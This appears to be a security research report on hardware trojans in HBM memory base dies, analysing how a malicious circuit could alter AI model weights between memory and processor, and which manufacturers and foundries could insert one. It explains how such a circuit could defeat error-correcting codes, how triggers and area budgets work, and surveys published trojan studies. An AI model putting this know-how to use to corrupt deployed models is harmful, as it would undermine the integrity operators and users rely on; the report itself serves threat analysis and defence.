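# Hardware Trojans in HBM Base Dies and Processing-in-Memory

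## How weights reach the processor, and where a trojan could sit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside a processor in the same package. The chips are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) states that all leading accelerators (the chips, such as GPUs, that train and run generative AI models) use HBM. While a model runs, HBM holds its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

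A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. A trojan in the memory could change weights on their way to the processor, so that the model misbehaves while every stored copy stays correct. Memory has always had room for such a circuit, and two recent changes have added more. Starting with HBM4, the generation now in production, most makers build the bottom chip of the stack on a manufacturing process meant for processors. Some memory can also now do arithmetic on the weights itself.

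### The parts of an HBM stack

The four to sixteen core dies store the data. The base die sits underneath them, and every bit that enters or leaves the core dies passes through it. Through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper connections through the chips, join the layers. Micron's 2021 technical brief, *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*, gives about 5,000 TSVs per layer for HBM2E. SK hynix listed more than 20,000 for its HBM4 part in a conference talk, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). These two companies and Samsung are the main makers of HBM.

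The HBM stack and the accelerator sit side by side on an interposer, a slab with very fine wiring that is usually made of silicon. An HBM3E stack needs over a thousand wires to its accelerator, more than a circuit board can fit into the space. HBM4 has 2,048 wires for data alone.

### The path of one weight

The weights stay in HBM while the model is in service, and the accelerator reads them again for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. HBM delivers data in blocks of 32 bytes, so each read returns sixteen two-byte weights. A model with 70 billion such weights that uses all of them for every token needs about 4.4 billion reads per token.

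Each read begins at the memory controller. In standard HBM the whole controller is on the accelerator, though some custom designs now move it into the base die. *Beyond Host-Side Control* (Yogananda and Li, 2026) describes how the controller's front end translates an address into a channel, bank, row and column, and how its scheduler then issues commands that respect the DRAM's timing rules.

1. An ACTIVATE command opens a row. Inside the core die a wire, the wordline, connects each cell of the row to its bitline, and the contents pass into a row buffer, as *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) explains.
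2. A READ command selects a column. The bank puts out 256 bits, which go over the bank's own bus to a buffer, over a second bus to a global bus controller, and from there into the TSVs. *RoMe* (2025) traces this stretch. An error corrector inside the core die repairs small faults on the way.
3. The bits come down into the central area of the base die. Repeaters pass them across to the PHY, the block of drivers and receivers that forms the stack's physical interface.
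4. Fine traces in the interposer carry them to the accelerator.
5. A second PHY receives them there, and the controller checks them for errors.
6. The on-chip network or a cache hands the weight to the multiplier.

The memory maker traditionally supplied everything in the first three steps, and the interposer came from a packaging company. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC, for instance, joins GPU and HBM in a process it calls CoWoS, according to DatacenterDynamics. The accelerator's designer was responsible for the last two steps but sometimes bought parts from other companies. For example, the design-software company Synopsys sells a ready-made PHY for HBM2 and HBM2E, according to SemiWiki.

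Three error codes protect data on this route, but only the memory controller's code covers all of it. According to *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), HBM4 allots four bytes per 32-byte block to the corrector inside the core die, one byte to the link between stack and accelerator, and two bytes to the controller. The corrector in the core die cannot catch faults in the TSVs, which come after it. The memory stores the controller's check bits alongside the data, and Micron stresses that its HBM2E does not check them itself.

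How much the controller's code would reveal depends on a little algebra. Write c for a valid block (data plus check bits), e for whatever changed on the way, and y = c + e for what arrives. The controller multiplies y by a fixed matrix H, chosen so that Hc = 0 for every valid block. The result is

s = Hy = Hc + He = He,

and the controller accepts the block when s = 0. It therefore accepts any change e that is itself a valid block. With sixteen check bits, a random error has that form about once in 65,000 cases, or 0.0015%, in line with the roughly 0.002% that Kim and colleagues quote for the code most systems use. That is a good rate against accidents. A deliberate change need not be random, though. H contains no secret key, and the check bits cross the base die together with the data, so a circuit there is in a position to alter both consistently. Vendors do keep some of their codes confidential,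 which is an obstacle, if a weaker one than cryptography.

### What the base die did up to HBM3E

Up to HBM3E, the base die was a simple chip. *DL-PIM* (2025) lists its contents as the PHY, a central area for TSVs, and an area for test logic and direct-access ports. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Samsung similarly described the standard base die as handling basic data and test-path functions, with the PHY as the largest block and passive routing over most of the area.

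Memory makers designed this logic themselves and produced it on their own DRAM lines, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), which cites the South Korean outlet Digital Daily. SemiAnalysis likewise reports that generations before HBM4 used the same process for core and base dies. ServeTheHome's account of the Samsung talk does not quite fit these reports, because it describes the base die as starting from an "older logic process". Transistors from a DRAM line are slower and less power-efficient than those from a modern logic process, which limited what anyone could usefully put on the base die.

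Still, even these older stacks, which predate HBM4, could alter or redirect data, including weights, between cell and processor as part of normal operation. Micron's brief describes data bus inversion, in which the sending side flips all eight bits of a byte when more than four of them would otherwise switch, and signals the flip on an extra wire. It also describes repairs that reroute a broken wire's signal to a neighbouring wire or replace a failing row with a spare, permanently if the host asks for a fuse to be blown.

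### Hardware trojans and the stages at which one can enter

*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) defines a hardware trojan as a malicious modification that changes a circuit's behaviour during operation. A trojan has a trigger, which waits for some condition, and a payload, which does the harm once the trigger activates it. An attacker wants a trigger that is small, hardly ever fires by chance, and fires reliably when intended.

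Ordinary testing misses trojans because their triggers rarely fire. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives the example of a trigger that responds to one of 2ⁿ input combinations. With n = 64, a tester trying a billion combinations a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. *TrojanLoC* (2025) classifies payloads by whether they change what the circuit computes, leak information, stop the system, or slow it down. A payload that alters weights belongs to the first class.

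A trojan can enter a chip at several points in its making, and the point of entry decides who could notice.

Chip designers buy finished circuits from other firms and place them in their own layouts, so a trojan could arrive inside a purchased block. Synopsys, for example, delivers parts of its HBM PHY as hard macrocells, which are blocks whose layout is already complete.

*Design.* Engineers describe a circuit's behaviour in code, software turns the code into a network of logic gates, and further software places and wires the gates. The output is a geometric drawing of the chip, called the reference layout. Someone with access to any of these steps can add circuitry, which then becomes part of the reference layout.

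*Fabrication.* The foundry receives the chip's layout and could alter it before making the chip. Trippel and colleagues study this case, assuming everyone else is honest. The attacker must find empty space for the extra transistors, connect the payload to an important wire, and wire the trigger to the payload, all without enlarging the chip. They examined more than 60 layouts of a processor and two accelerator circuits and found that every existing layout defence left openings. They did not test a memory base die. A die that is mostly passive routing would seem to offer plenty of space, and its important wires are the data lines.

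Packaging firms assemble chips from different suppliers, and a substituted chip or interposer could enter at this stage. In *2.5D Root of Trust*, Knechtel (2026) argues that any component in such a package, including the interconnect, may come from an untrusted vendor. Patel and colleagues describe a trade in second-hand HBM stacks, which buyers in China desolder from finished GPU packages to reuse.

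Comparing a finished chip with its reference layout can expose a change made at the foundry or later, but not a trojan that the designers or their suppliers drew into the layout, because the chip would match the layout.

A trojan in the base die would also have trouble identifying weights, because data arrive there as unlabelled 32-byte blocks. The accelerator and its software decide which addresses hold weights and how to spread a model over channels and stacks, so a single base die receives a fragment of the model, with no indication of which layer a number belongs to. A trojan there could therefore corrupt a model at random much more easily than it could steer the model's behavior.

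### Weight integrity

Weight integrity means that a computation uses exactly the weights the operator loaded. Let W(a) be the value the operator wrote to address a, and R(a, t) the value that reaches the arithmetic unit when the unit reads address a at time t. Integrity requires R(a, t) = W(a) for every read. A correct value from the wrong address violates it, as does a single wrong read among billions.

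Secrecy is a separate property, which requires that no unauthorised party learns W. A company that publishes its model's weights has given up secrecy but still needs integrity. A trojan that copies weights out without changing anything breaks only secrecy. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the same distinction and find that secrecy has received more attention and that integrity has no equivalent framework.

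They are mostly concerned with poisoned training data. They recommend checksums and signed checkpoints against an attacker who replaces the whole set of weights, and they consider direct tampering with weights fairly easy to detect because developers can compare the result with logged copies. Both defences check W, the stored weights. A trojan on the read path changes R without changing W. An operator could also read the weights back from HBM and hash them, which would at least test the real path. But a matching hash verifies only the reads made during the test, and a trojan with a rare trigger could stay inactive through all of them.

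### Points of trust, and five questions

A point of trust is a party whose misconduct or compromise could break a guarantee without any other party's check revealing it. Whether a party is a point of trust depends on the guarantee. For example, a memory maker whose stacks fail early reduces a system's availability, but everyone notices the failures, so the maker is not a point of trust for availability.

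A party's own checks do not count when deciding whether it is a point of trust. SK hynix tests each finished stack before it goes to packaging, which catches defects but gives no assurance against tampering by SK hynix or by an intruder who controls its tests. Checks by others count only if somebody carries them out. Being a point of trust is therefore different from being part of the trusted computing base, which comprises all the parts of a system that must behave correctly for its guarantees to hold. The base die is part of the trusted computing base in any system that depends on the memory to return weights unaltered, but whether its maker is a point of trust depends on who else checks the die and what they could detect.

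For any memory design, five questions bring this out. The HBM3E base die provides the baseline answers.

1. Who designs the circuit? The memory maker.
2. Who fabricates it? The memory maker again, on its own DRAM lines.
3. Which data pass through it? All of them, including the check bits that belong to the controller.
4. Who holds the reference layout? The memory maker, which had no outside foundry to send it to. A buyer who cut a chip open would have had no drawing to compare it with, unless the maker supplied one.
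5. Which check lies outside its reach? The controller's error code, which runs on another company's chip. The circuit that does the checking is out of the base die's reach, but the bits it checks are not.

If these answers are right, any operator that relied on the error code alone to protect the integrity of weights in an HBM3E stack was already trusting the stack's maker not to tamper with them.

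## Memory trojans demonstrated in published research

No published study appears to have built or simulated a trojan in an HBM base die. However, researchers have demonstrated trojans on either side of it, in the DRAM that stores the data and in the memory controllers and accelerators that receive it. The DRAM and memory controller trojans have only been simulated. In 2021, another group had a foundry make a chip containing trojans, but these leaked encryption keys and did not alter the data.

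### A trojan in the DRAM itself

A DRAM chip consists mostly of cells, but it also needs support circuits that open rows, hold idle rows closed and rewrite each row before its charge leaks away. *TrappeD* (Nagarajan, De and colleagues, 2020) presents trojans that misuse these circuits and leave the cells alone. An earlier trojan for SRAM, the fast memory inside processors, had to connect to individual cells, and the trojans in *TrappeD* avoid this because cells sit so close together that there may be no room for a connection.

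In simulation, one of the trojans made cells lose their charge early. At the stronger of two settings, 43.6% of simulated cells holding a 1 failed within five milliseconds. Another trojan copied a victim's data into a row the attacker could read, and a variant overwrote the victim's data instead.

The paper assumes a dishonest manufacturer who alters the chip's layout before production, but its demonstration on a complete system requires more than that. Nagarajan and colleagues used an emulator of RocketChip, an open-source processor design, and put the trigger in the processor's cache and the payload in the DRAM. A real attacker would have to alter two chips, which normally come from different companies, send a signal from one to the other, and run a program on the machine to fire the trigger. The emulated payload was a stand-in that copied one address to another, so the simulated DRAM circuit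 has never worked inside a computer, even an emulated one.

They argue that factory tests would not produce the accesses that fire the trigger, and that the trigger is too small to notice by optical inspection or power measurement, but they had no chip on which to test these claims. They concede that an error-detecting code would catch crude corruption unless the attacker changed the check bits to match. Copying an entire row may evade the code, because the check bits sit in the same row and would presumably be copied with the data.

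### Trojans in the controller and the accelerator

A memory controller sits at the other end of the link from a base die and handles the same traffic. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu et al., 2019) considers a company that sells memory-controller designs to accelerator makers and hides a trojan in its product. The paper assumes that the rest of the system is trustworthy and that the attacker knows neither the model nor the software that runs it.

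The trojan fires when the accelerator processes a special kind of image. The controller then sets a random part of the network's intermediate results to zero on their way to memory. In tests on three older image classifiers, this could destroy more than 90% of the normal accuracy. The trigger fired on all the special images, even after the researchers added noise or cropped, scaled and slightly rotated them. About 0.02% of 1.28 million ordinary photographs set it off by mistake, according to the paper's table (the text gives 0.2%). A version with twice the checking hardware had no false alarms.

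*Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, added a targeted attack. The controller sends the arithmetic units a doctored image instead of the one the memory returned, to make the classifier give an answer the attacker chose. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on the four models used to prepare the doctored images, and more than 60% of the time on four others.

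Neither version changes the weights, but the targeted attack already sends the arithmetic unit a value that differs from the one in memory, which is the step an attack on weights would need. The researchers wrote the trojan in a hardware description language and used design software to turn it into gates, which gave them its size, but they emulated its effects in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. They tested detectability only through false alarms, because they reasoned that a buyer of the controller would have no clean design to compare it with and could find the trojan only by noticing strange outputs.

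In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) put a trojan into a commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU. The trojan replaces 30 weights, or 0.069% of a traffic-sign recognition model, as they stream into the accelerator. The model then mistakes a stop sign for a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covers 6.25% of the image, and otherwise works normally. The stored model never changes, so cryptographic checks on it pass. Of these studies, this one shows most directly that hardware can corrupt the weights a model uses while the stored weights stay correct.

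The attack is hard to carry out, however. Attackers have to insert the trojan during design or manufacturing, then gain access to the device once it is in use, extract the model and load the 30 replacement values. Warnecke and colleagues think that nation-states and multinational corporations could do this. It is also unclear how the attack scales to larger models. The traffic-sign model has only about 43,000 weights. Replacing the same share of a model with 70 billion weights would mean changing 48 million, although a large model might need a much smaller share.

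Trojans can also attack the arithmetic without changing memory or weights. Clements and Lao (2018) describe *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on hardware trojans in neural networks. They altered on average 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a small digit recogniser, which made it misread a chosen input. Their attacker knew every weight because the victim had fixed the whole network in the chip. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes a trojan inserted while software converts a trained network into a circuit. It passed through the whole design flow undetected and lowered accuracy on a real circuit board, with almost no loss of speed.

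### A trojan in real silicon

Perez and Pagliarini (2021), in *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, asked whether one dishonest foundry employee could add a trojan to a customer's finished layout in the short time before production starts. They assumed the attacker had the layout and the foundry's own libraries of standard gates, but none of the customer's source files, and could recognise a cipher circuit in the layout.

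Perez and Pagliarini added trojans to four cipher circuits using a chip-design software feature meant for late corrections. The computing took 1 hour and 11 minutes, with six minutes spent on inserting the trojans and the rest on analyzing the layout. Producing the original layout had taken more than five hours. These figures exclude the time a person would need to find the right wires, which the researchers considered too dependent on skill to estimate.

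A partner foundry made the chip in a 65-nanometre process. All 25 packaged samples worked normally while leaking data. After each encryption, the trojan varied the chip's power consumption in steps that encoded bits of the key, and the researchers read a known eight-bit pattern from these steps. In the fastest of the four circuits, however, the design software had to scatter the trojan's gates over whatever space was free, and the power steps were about a quarter of the size expected from simulation. They were still readable, but the gap is a reason for caution about the DRAM trojans, which depend on fine differences in voltage and timing and which nobody has manufactured.

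Functional tests could not have found these trojans, because no output was ever wrong. Perez and Pagliarini think measurements of signal delay would probably miss them too. But they expect that specialised power analysis could find the trojans, since they fire after every encryption, and that stripping the chip layer by layer would probably reveal them, though chip companies do not do this as standard practice. These are the researchers' judgements, as they did not run the detection methods on their chip. A trojan that corrupts weights does produce wrong outputs, so it could pass functional tests only by firing rarely.

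### How large the added circuits were

Every study reports a tiny trojan, but the percentages depend heavily on what the researchers compared it with.

| Trojan | Added circuit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, trigger only | 43 µm² | 0.00005% of a typical memory chip |
| Zhao and colleagues | 798 µm² | 0.088% of a memory controller |
| Hu and colleagues, targeted attack | 2,161 µm² | 0.24% of a memory controller, or 0.00065% of an accelerator like Google's first TPU |
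| Warnecke and colleagues | not given as an area | 0.24% more circuitry in the accelerator |
| Perez and Pagliarini | fits into existing gaps | fills another 1 to 12 percentage points of each cipher circuit's area |

The 2,161 µm² circuit would take up about 0.002% of a 100 mm² base die. The controller in the study served a 64-bit memory bus, however, and HBM4 has 2,048 data wires, so watching all of them might take 32 copies, or 0.07% of the die. This crude estimate ignores differences in speed and manufacturing process, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before size became the attacker's main obstacle.

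### Stacked memory and chiplets since 2025

Research on chiplets, separately made chips that share a package, has come closer to the base die. Halder and Ray, in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs* (2025), note that the inner layers of a stack are hard to inspect without destroying it. They add that a trojan could stay dormant until triggered by temperatures or signals that occur only in the assembled stack, and so pass every test on the separate dies. They find comparatively little research on trojans in interposers and TSVs, and they propose a threat model but do not test it experimentally.

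According to Knechtel, earlier work showed that a malicious chiplet can snoop on, forge, modify or divert traffic on a network that several chiplets share. A review by Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, applies this to language models, whose weights cross the package in highly predictable patterns. The review mostly covers chiplets that steal weights or work out a model's structure, and it calls the weaknesses of multi-vendor systems "a critical and unaddressed security gap". Unlike those chiplets, a base die has no obvious way to interfere with the traffic of other stacks, which have their own links to the accelerator, but it can reach its own stack's data without forging or diverting anything.

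*On the Thermal Vulnerability of 3D-Stacked High-Bandwidth Memory Architectures* (Elahi and Badawy, 2025) deals with HBM specifically, but not with trojans. Elahi and Badawy anticipate that a hostile program could heat the memory banks around a victim's data, delaying access to that data. In this scenario, the chip has not been tampered with and the data stay correct. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) concerns secrecy, specifically the use of one chiplet to observe another.

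There is even less published evidence on trojans in memory that computes. The survey *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) finds that trojans in in-memory computing have received less study than side channels and injected faults. It describes one supply-chain trojan that recovered more than 90% of a network's weights, but only in simulation. That trojan targets analogue non-volatile memory, which works quite differently from the DRAM-based PIM sold for accelerators.

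Some new memory research still assumes that the manufacturer is honest. *Terracotta* (2026), a design for a programmable memory controller, lists the DRAM vendor as trusted. This assumption is reasonable for its goal of stopping hostile software from reprogramming the controller, but a design that relies on it offers no protection against the vendor.

### Known cases in commercial memory

Neither the TrappeD paper nor the 2019 controller paper names a confirmed trojan in a commercial memory chip. The only real-world incident Nagarajan and colleagues cite comes from a 2018 Bloomberg story, which alleged that Chinese manufacturers had added a chip to server motherboards used by Amazon, Apple and others. The companies denied it, and the alleged tampering did not involve altered memory.

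The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no such trojan exists. Neither paper set out to survey incidents, and a trojan of the kind they describe would be hard to find in a chip that nobody takes apart. Without known cases, any estimate of how likely a memory trojan is has to rest on what attackers could do and would want to do.

### What carries over to an HBM base die

The assumption that the attacker can reach the data applies almost unchanged to the base die. All of the stack's traffic passes through the base die, so the trigger and payload could share that chip instead of being split across two, as in TrappeD. A trojan in the controller can change data after the error check on a read, or before the check bits are computed on a write. This gives it an advantage over a trojan in the base die, whose changes have to get past the check.

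The insertion experiment applies to any base die that an outside foundry makes for a memory maker on a logic process, because such a die uses the same kind of standard gates and design software as the 2021 chip. It applies less well to older base dies made on a DRAM line. The experiment also matters less if the memory maker is the attacker, because the maker can draw the trojan into the reference layout and has no deadline.

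The published triggers transfer badly to language models. Zhao and colleagues' triggers rely on recognising an image in memory, and nobody has shown that a circuit could recognise a chosen prompt from the data a language model keeps in HBM. False alarms are also a much bigger problem at this scale. At 4.4 billion reads per token, a trigger that fired by chance once in a trillion reads would go off about every 230 tokens. An access pattern that is rare on an ordinary computer may be routine on a server that reads the same weights all day.

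An attacker who wanted to steer a model from the base die would also have a timing problem. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan required replacement values computed from the finished model, but a memory stack leaves the factory before many of the models it will hold exist. The attacker would therefore need a way to load new values later, or would have to target a model whose weights were already known. Random corruption requires neither, but operators are more likely to notice it.

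## Standard HBM4 base dies from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

Who could put a trojan into a base die depends on who makes it, and the three main HBM makers have different arrangements for HBM4. SK hynix buys its base dies from TSMC, Samsung uses its own foundry division, and Micron makes its own but will switch to TSMC for HBM4E, a faster version due in 2027. These arrangements apply to standard HBM, which follows the common interface set by the industry body JEDEC. Custom HBM, whose base die is designed around one customer, involves more companies.

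### Why 2,048 wires favoured a logic process

HBM4 doubles a stack's data wires from 1,024 to 2,048 and its independent channels from 16 to 32, and the base die has to carry all of them between the TSVs and the PHY. A logic process offers smaller, denser transistors than a DRAM process, and more of the metal layers that carry signals above them. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, give these as advantages of switching to a logic process in their account of Samsung's HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* calls it "close to impossible" to route such a base die properly on a DRAM process. Micron's HBM4 suggests that this is too strong, since its base die is made on a DRAM process.

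Power pushed the makers in the same direction. The power it takes to switch a set of wires grows with their number n, their speed f and the square of the voltage V:

P ∝ n f V²

Samsung doubled the number of wires and raised the speed of each from at most 9.6 to 11.7 gigabits per second. At the old voltage of 1.1 V, the interface would have needed about 2.4 times the power. Samsung lowered the voltage to 0.75 V, which reduces the factor to 2 × 1.22 × (0.75/1.1)² ≈ 1.13. This estimate ignores any change in the wires, but it shows why the makers wanted transistors that stay fast at low voltage.

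SK hynix gave another reason when it announced its partnership with TSMC in April 2024. It wanted to fit additional functions into the limited space of the base die, according to EDACafe's *SK hynix Partners with TSMC to Strengthen HBM Technological Leadership*. Of the three reasons, this one is the most directly relevant to trojans, because space for additional functions can also hold a hidden function.

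### The processes TSMC offers

In 2024 TSMC presented two processes for HBM4 base dies. N12FFC+ belongs to the 12 nm class and descends from an older 16 nm process, and N5 belongs to the 5 nm class. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes*, gives TSMC's comparison:

| | N12FFC+ | N5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area of the same logic | 1 | 0.39 |
| Speed at the same power | 1 | 1.55 |
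| Power at the same speed | 1 | 0.35 |

The last two rows are alternatives, so a designer can take the full speed gain, the full power reduction, or part of each.

The area figure has an odd consequence for a base die. Most chips get smaller when a designer moves them to a denser process. A base die has to support the core dies above it, so its outline can't shrink much, and the saved area becomes free space. If the logic on a 12 nm base die took up 10 mm², the same logic on N5 would take up 3.9 mm² and leave 6.1 mm² over. (The TSVs and the contacts to the interposer would not shrink along with it.)

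TSMC pitched N12FFC+ as the cost-effective choice. It recommended N5 for dies with more logic and for stacking memory directly on top of a processor, which needs contacts only 6 to 9 micrometres apart. Direct stacking on N5 base dies seems to have lost priority. Tom's Hardware reports that neither TSMC nor its partners mentioned it at a TSMC forum in November 2025. The newer option was N3P, a 3 nm process for custom HBM4E.

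### SK hynix

SK hynix's HBM4 combines its own core dies with a 12 nm base die from TSMC. DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* cites Korean press coverage of SK hynix's exhibit at a TSMC symposium in 2026 for this. The Nation's *Samsung wins 'world's first' battle in HBM4 race* gives 14 nm. Both figures describe the same older class of logic process, so the difference hardly matters here.

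SK hynix appears to design the base die itself. Its American subsidiary has a design team in San Jose, California, that works with major US customers on base dies, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026), which cites the Korean outlet NewsPim. TSMC fabricates the die, presumably in Taiwan, though it also has plants abroad. SK hynix, whose main memory plants are in South Korea, then stacks the core dies on top and tests the completed stack.

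The finished stack often goes back to TSMC, which mounts it beside the accelerator. TSMC also fabricates Nvidia's GPUs, so in an Nvidia package with SK hynix memory, the same foundry may have made both the base die that delivers the weights and the GPU that checks them for errors.

### Samsung

Samsung began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026, with a 4 nm base die from its own foundry. Samsung (2026) says that its foundry and memory businesses cooperate closely and that it has in-house packaging expertise. So one company draws the layout, fabricates the base and DRAM dies, stacks them and tests the stack. The announcement does not name the plants, but Samsung's main sites for all these steps are in South Korea.

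Ahmad and colleagues think Samsung's 4 nm base die costs more than either rival's, even if the foundry gives Samsung's memory business a discount, and they interpret the choice as a bid to win on speed. Samsung plans to keep the 4 nm process for HBM4E and move to 2 nm for HBM5. *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base dies* (Wang, 2026) also reports the HBM5 plan.

For standard HBM4, Samsung has changed the process used to make the base die since HBM3E, but not who designs the die, who fabricates it or who holds the reference layout. Samsung's two businesses could check each other's work, but that would not help a buyer who distrusted Samsung.

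### Micron

Published accounts disagree about who makes Micron's HBM4 base die. Tom's Hardware states that Micron, Samsung and SK hynix all worked with TSMC to produce HBM4 base dies, and in 2024 Shilov expected Micron to become a TSMC customer. But in Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), its chief executive told investors that the base die and the core dies are "designed and manufactured in-house". Ahmad and colleagues also list the base die as internal. A company's repeated statements to its investors are better evidence than a trade article's summary of the whole industry, so Micron very probably makes the HBM4 base die itself.

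Micron's process is harder to identify. The company calls it "advanced CMOS", but most digital circuits are built in CMOS, including the support circuits on a DRAM chip. The Nation describes the die as DRAM-based. Micron also mentions advanced metallization, meaning better wiring, which a DRAM process would need for a 2,048-bit interface. If the die does come from an adapted DRAM line, the wider interface did not require a foundry's logic process, though it made one attractive. Micron reports speeds above 11 gigabits per second per wire, well over the standard's 8.

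Micron does not say in these remarks which plant makes the base die. It fabricates advanced DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, and is building a facility in Singapore to assemble and test HBM, which should start contributing to supply in 2027. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026, so those stacks must be assembled elsewhere.

Micron's arrangement will change with HBM4E. Micron first mentioned TSMC, an outside foundry, only in connection with customised dies, as in Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs*. By September 2025, it planned to have TSMC make the base dies for both standard and customised HBM4E, according to its *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). A Micron executive confirmed this in May 2026 and said that the first HBM4E product will be a standard one, according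 to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026).

| | SK hynix HBM4 | Samsung HBM4 | Micron HBM4 | Micron standard HBM4E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws the layout | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | Probably Micron |
| Fabricates the base die | TSMC, 12 nm | Samsung, 4 nm | Micron, own process | TSMC |
| Stacks and tests | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | Micron |
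| Base die probably made in | Taiwan | South Korea | Taiwan or Japan | Taiwan |

### Reported changes of supplier in 2026

These arrangements may not last. In August 2026 the Korean newspaper Herald Business reported that SK hynix was considering Intel's foundry for some of its HBM4E base dies to reduce costs. Herald Business estimates that a TSMC base die for HBM4 may already cost three to four times as much as one of SK hynix's own core dies, and long-term contracts make it difficult to pass the increase on to customers. According to TrendForce, SK hynix replied that it could not easily confirm details of its plans and that "some of the reports are not true", without identifying which ones.

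Design & Reuse's *SK Hynix Next-Gen HBM Memory to Use Intel EMIB-T Packaging* (2026) reports that at an August conference, SK hynix discussed integrating its memory with EMIB, Intel's method for joining chips in a package. SK hynix has therefore spoken publicly about Intel packaging its finished stacks, but the claim that Intel would make its base dies is still only a press report.

SK hynix may also move to TSMC's 3 nm process for HBM4E, with 12 nm still possible for some customers, according to a Chosun Daily claim relayed in TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs TSMC 3nm for HBM4E Logic Dies* (2026). This claim warrants some caution because TrendForce previously relayed a Korean newspaper's claim that SK hynix would use TSMC's 3 nm process for HBM4, but the product arrived with a 12 nm die.

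Samsung is also reportedly turning to TSMC for some custom base dies, including those for an Nvidia design (Hsiao, 2026, *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*; Schilling, *Für NVHBM*). Of these possible changes, only Micron's move to TSMC has been confirmed by the company.

A second foundry would make the hardware harder to check later. Foundries have different design rules, so SK hynix could not send TSMC's layout to Intel and would need a second layout for the same product. A buyer who wanted to compare a die with its reference layout would first have to find out which foundry had made the die. But a trojan that one foundry inserted would reach only part of SK hynix's output.

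### How much fits into one square millimetre

Suppose a base die has one square millimetre of unused space, about 1% of a 100 mm² die. A 12 nm process fits very roughly 30 million transistors into that area, about as many as a complete desktop processor had in 2000. The die size and density are round numbers assumed for this comparison. By TSMC's ratio, N5 would fit 30/0.39, or about 77 million, transistors into the same area.

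The published trojans are far smaller than the spare square millimetre. Watching all of HBM4's data wires would take roughly 32 copies of Hu and colleagues' controller trojan, which would together occupy about 0.07 mm², or one-fourteenth of that space.

A DRAM process would not change this result. Even at a tenth of the transistor density, the square millimetre would still hold three million transistors, about as many as the first Pentium processor. The older base dies also had enough room, because passive routing covered most of their area.

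A dishonest foundry may not be able to use all the free space on a die, however, because it has to work with whatever gaps the layout leaves. Scattered gaps weakened one of Perez and Pagliarini's trojans. A memory maker hiding a trojan in its own die could reserve a suitable spot for it.

The manufacturing process does make a real difference for a trojan that has to store a lot of data. An attack like Warnecke and colleagues', scaled up to 48 million replacement weights for a 70-billion-weight model, would have to hold 768 million bits. On-chip memory usually needs six transistors per bit, so the trojan would need 4.6 billion transistors. At the assumed 12 nm density, they would take up about 150 mm², which is more than the whole die. If the attacker spread the values over eight stacks, each base die would need about 19 mm² on the 12 nm process or 7.5 mm² on N5. These figures are probably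 too high, because memory packs more tightly than other logic and an attack might work with far fewer weights.

### Does a logic process create the danger?

HBM4 gives the maker of a standard base die little new opportunity to insert a Trojan. The maker of an HBM3E base die already had access to every weight and its check bits, and enough area for a small circuit.

A simple trojan that watched one part of the interface and compared passing blocks with a fixed pattern would have had to work nearly as fast in HBM3E as in HBM4. Both generations divide their data wires into groups of 32, called pseudo-channels, and each wire carries eight bits of a 32-byte block. At 9.6 gigabits per second per wire, an HBM3E pseudo-channel delivers a block every 0.83 nanoseconds. In Samsung's HBM4, at 11.7 gigabits per second, it takes 0.68 nanoseconds. Total traffic has more than doubled mainly because HBM4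 has twice as many pseudo-channels.

Faster and denser transistors let a circuit do more with each block. It could carry out more steps before the next block arrives, combine information from many reads, or hold more data of its own, all while drawing less power. Samsung's self-test circuits provide some evidence that this matters in practice. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the power and area limits of a DRAM process restricted the tester in HBM3E to a small set of fixed patterns, whereas the one in HBM4 is programmable and can issue the full range of memory commands at full speed. An attacker trying to add a complex circuit to the older die would have faced the same limits.

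This extra capability matters most for steering a model. Random corruption needs little circuitry, which a DRAM process could supply, but recognising a particular prompt or layer would presumably take much more. A logic process can supply that circuitry, though the other obstacles to steering remain.

Using an outside foundry is a separate change from adopting a logic process, although the two often come together. SK hynix has done both, and Micron will do so with HBM4E. Samsung has adopted a logic process without an outside foundry. Staff at an outside foundry can alter the die after the memory maker has finished the layout, which no outside company could do when the maker did everything itself.

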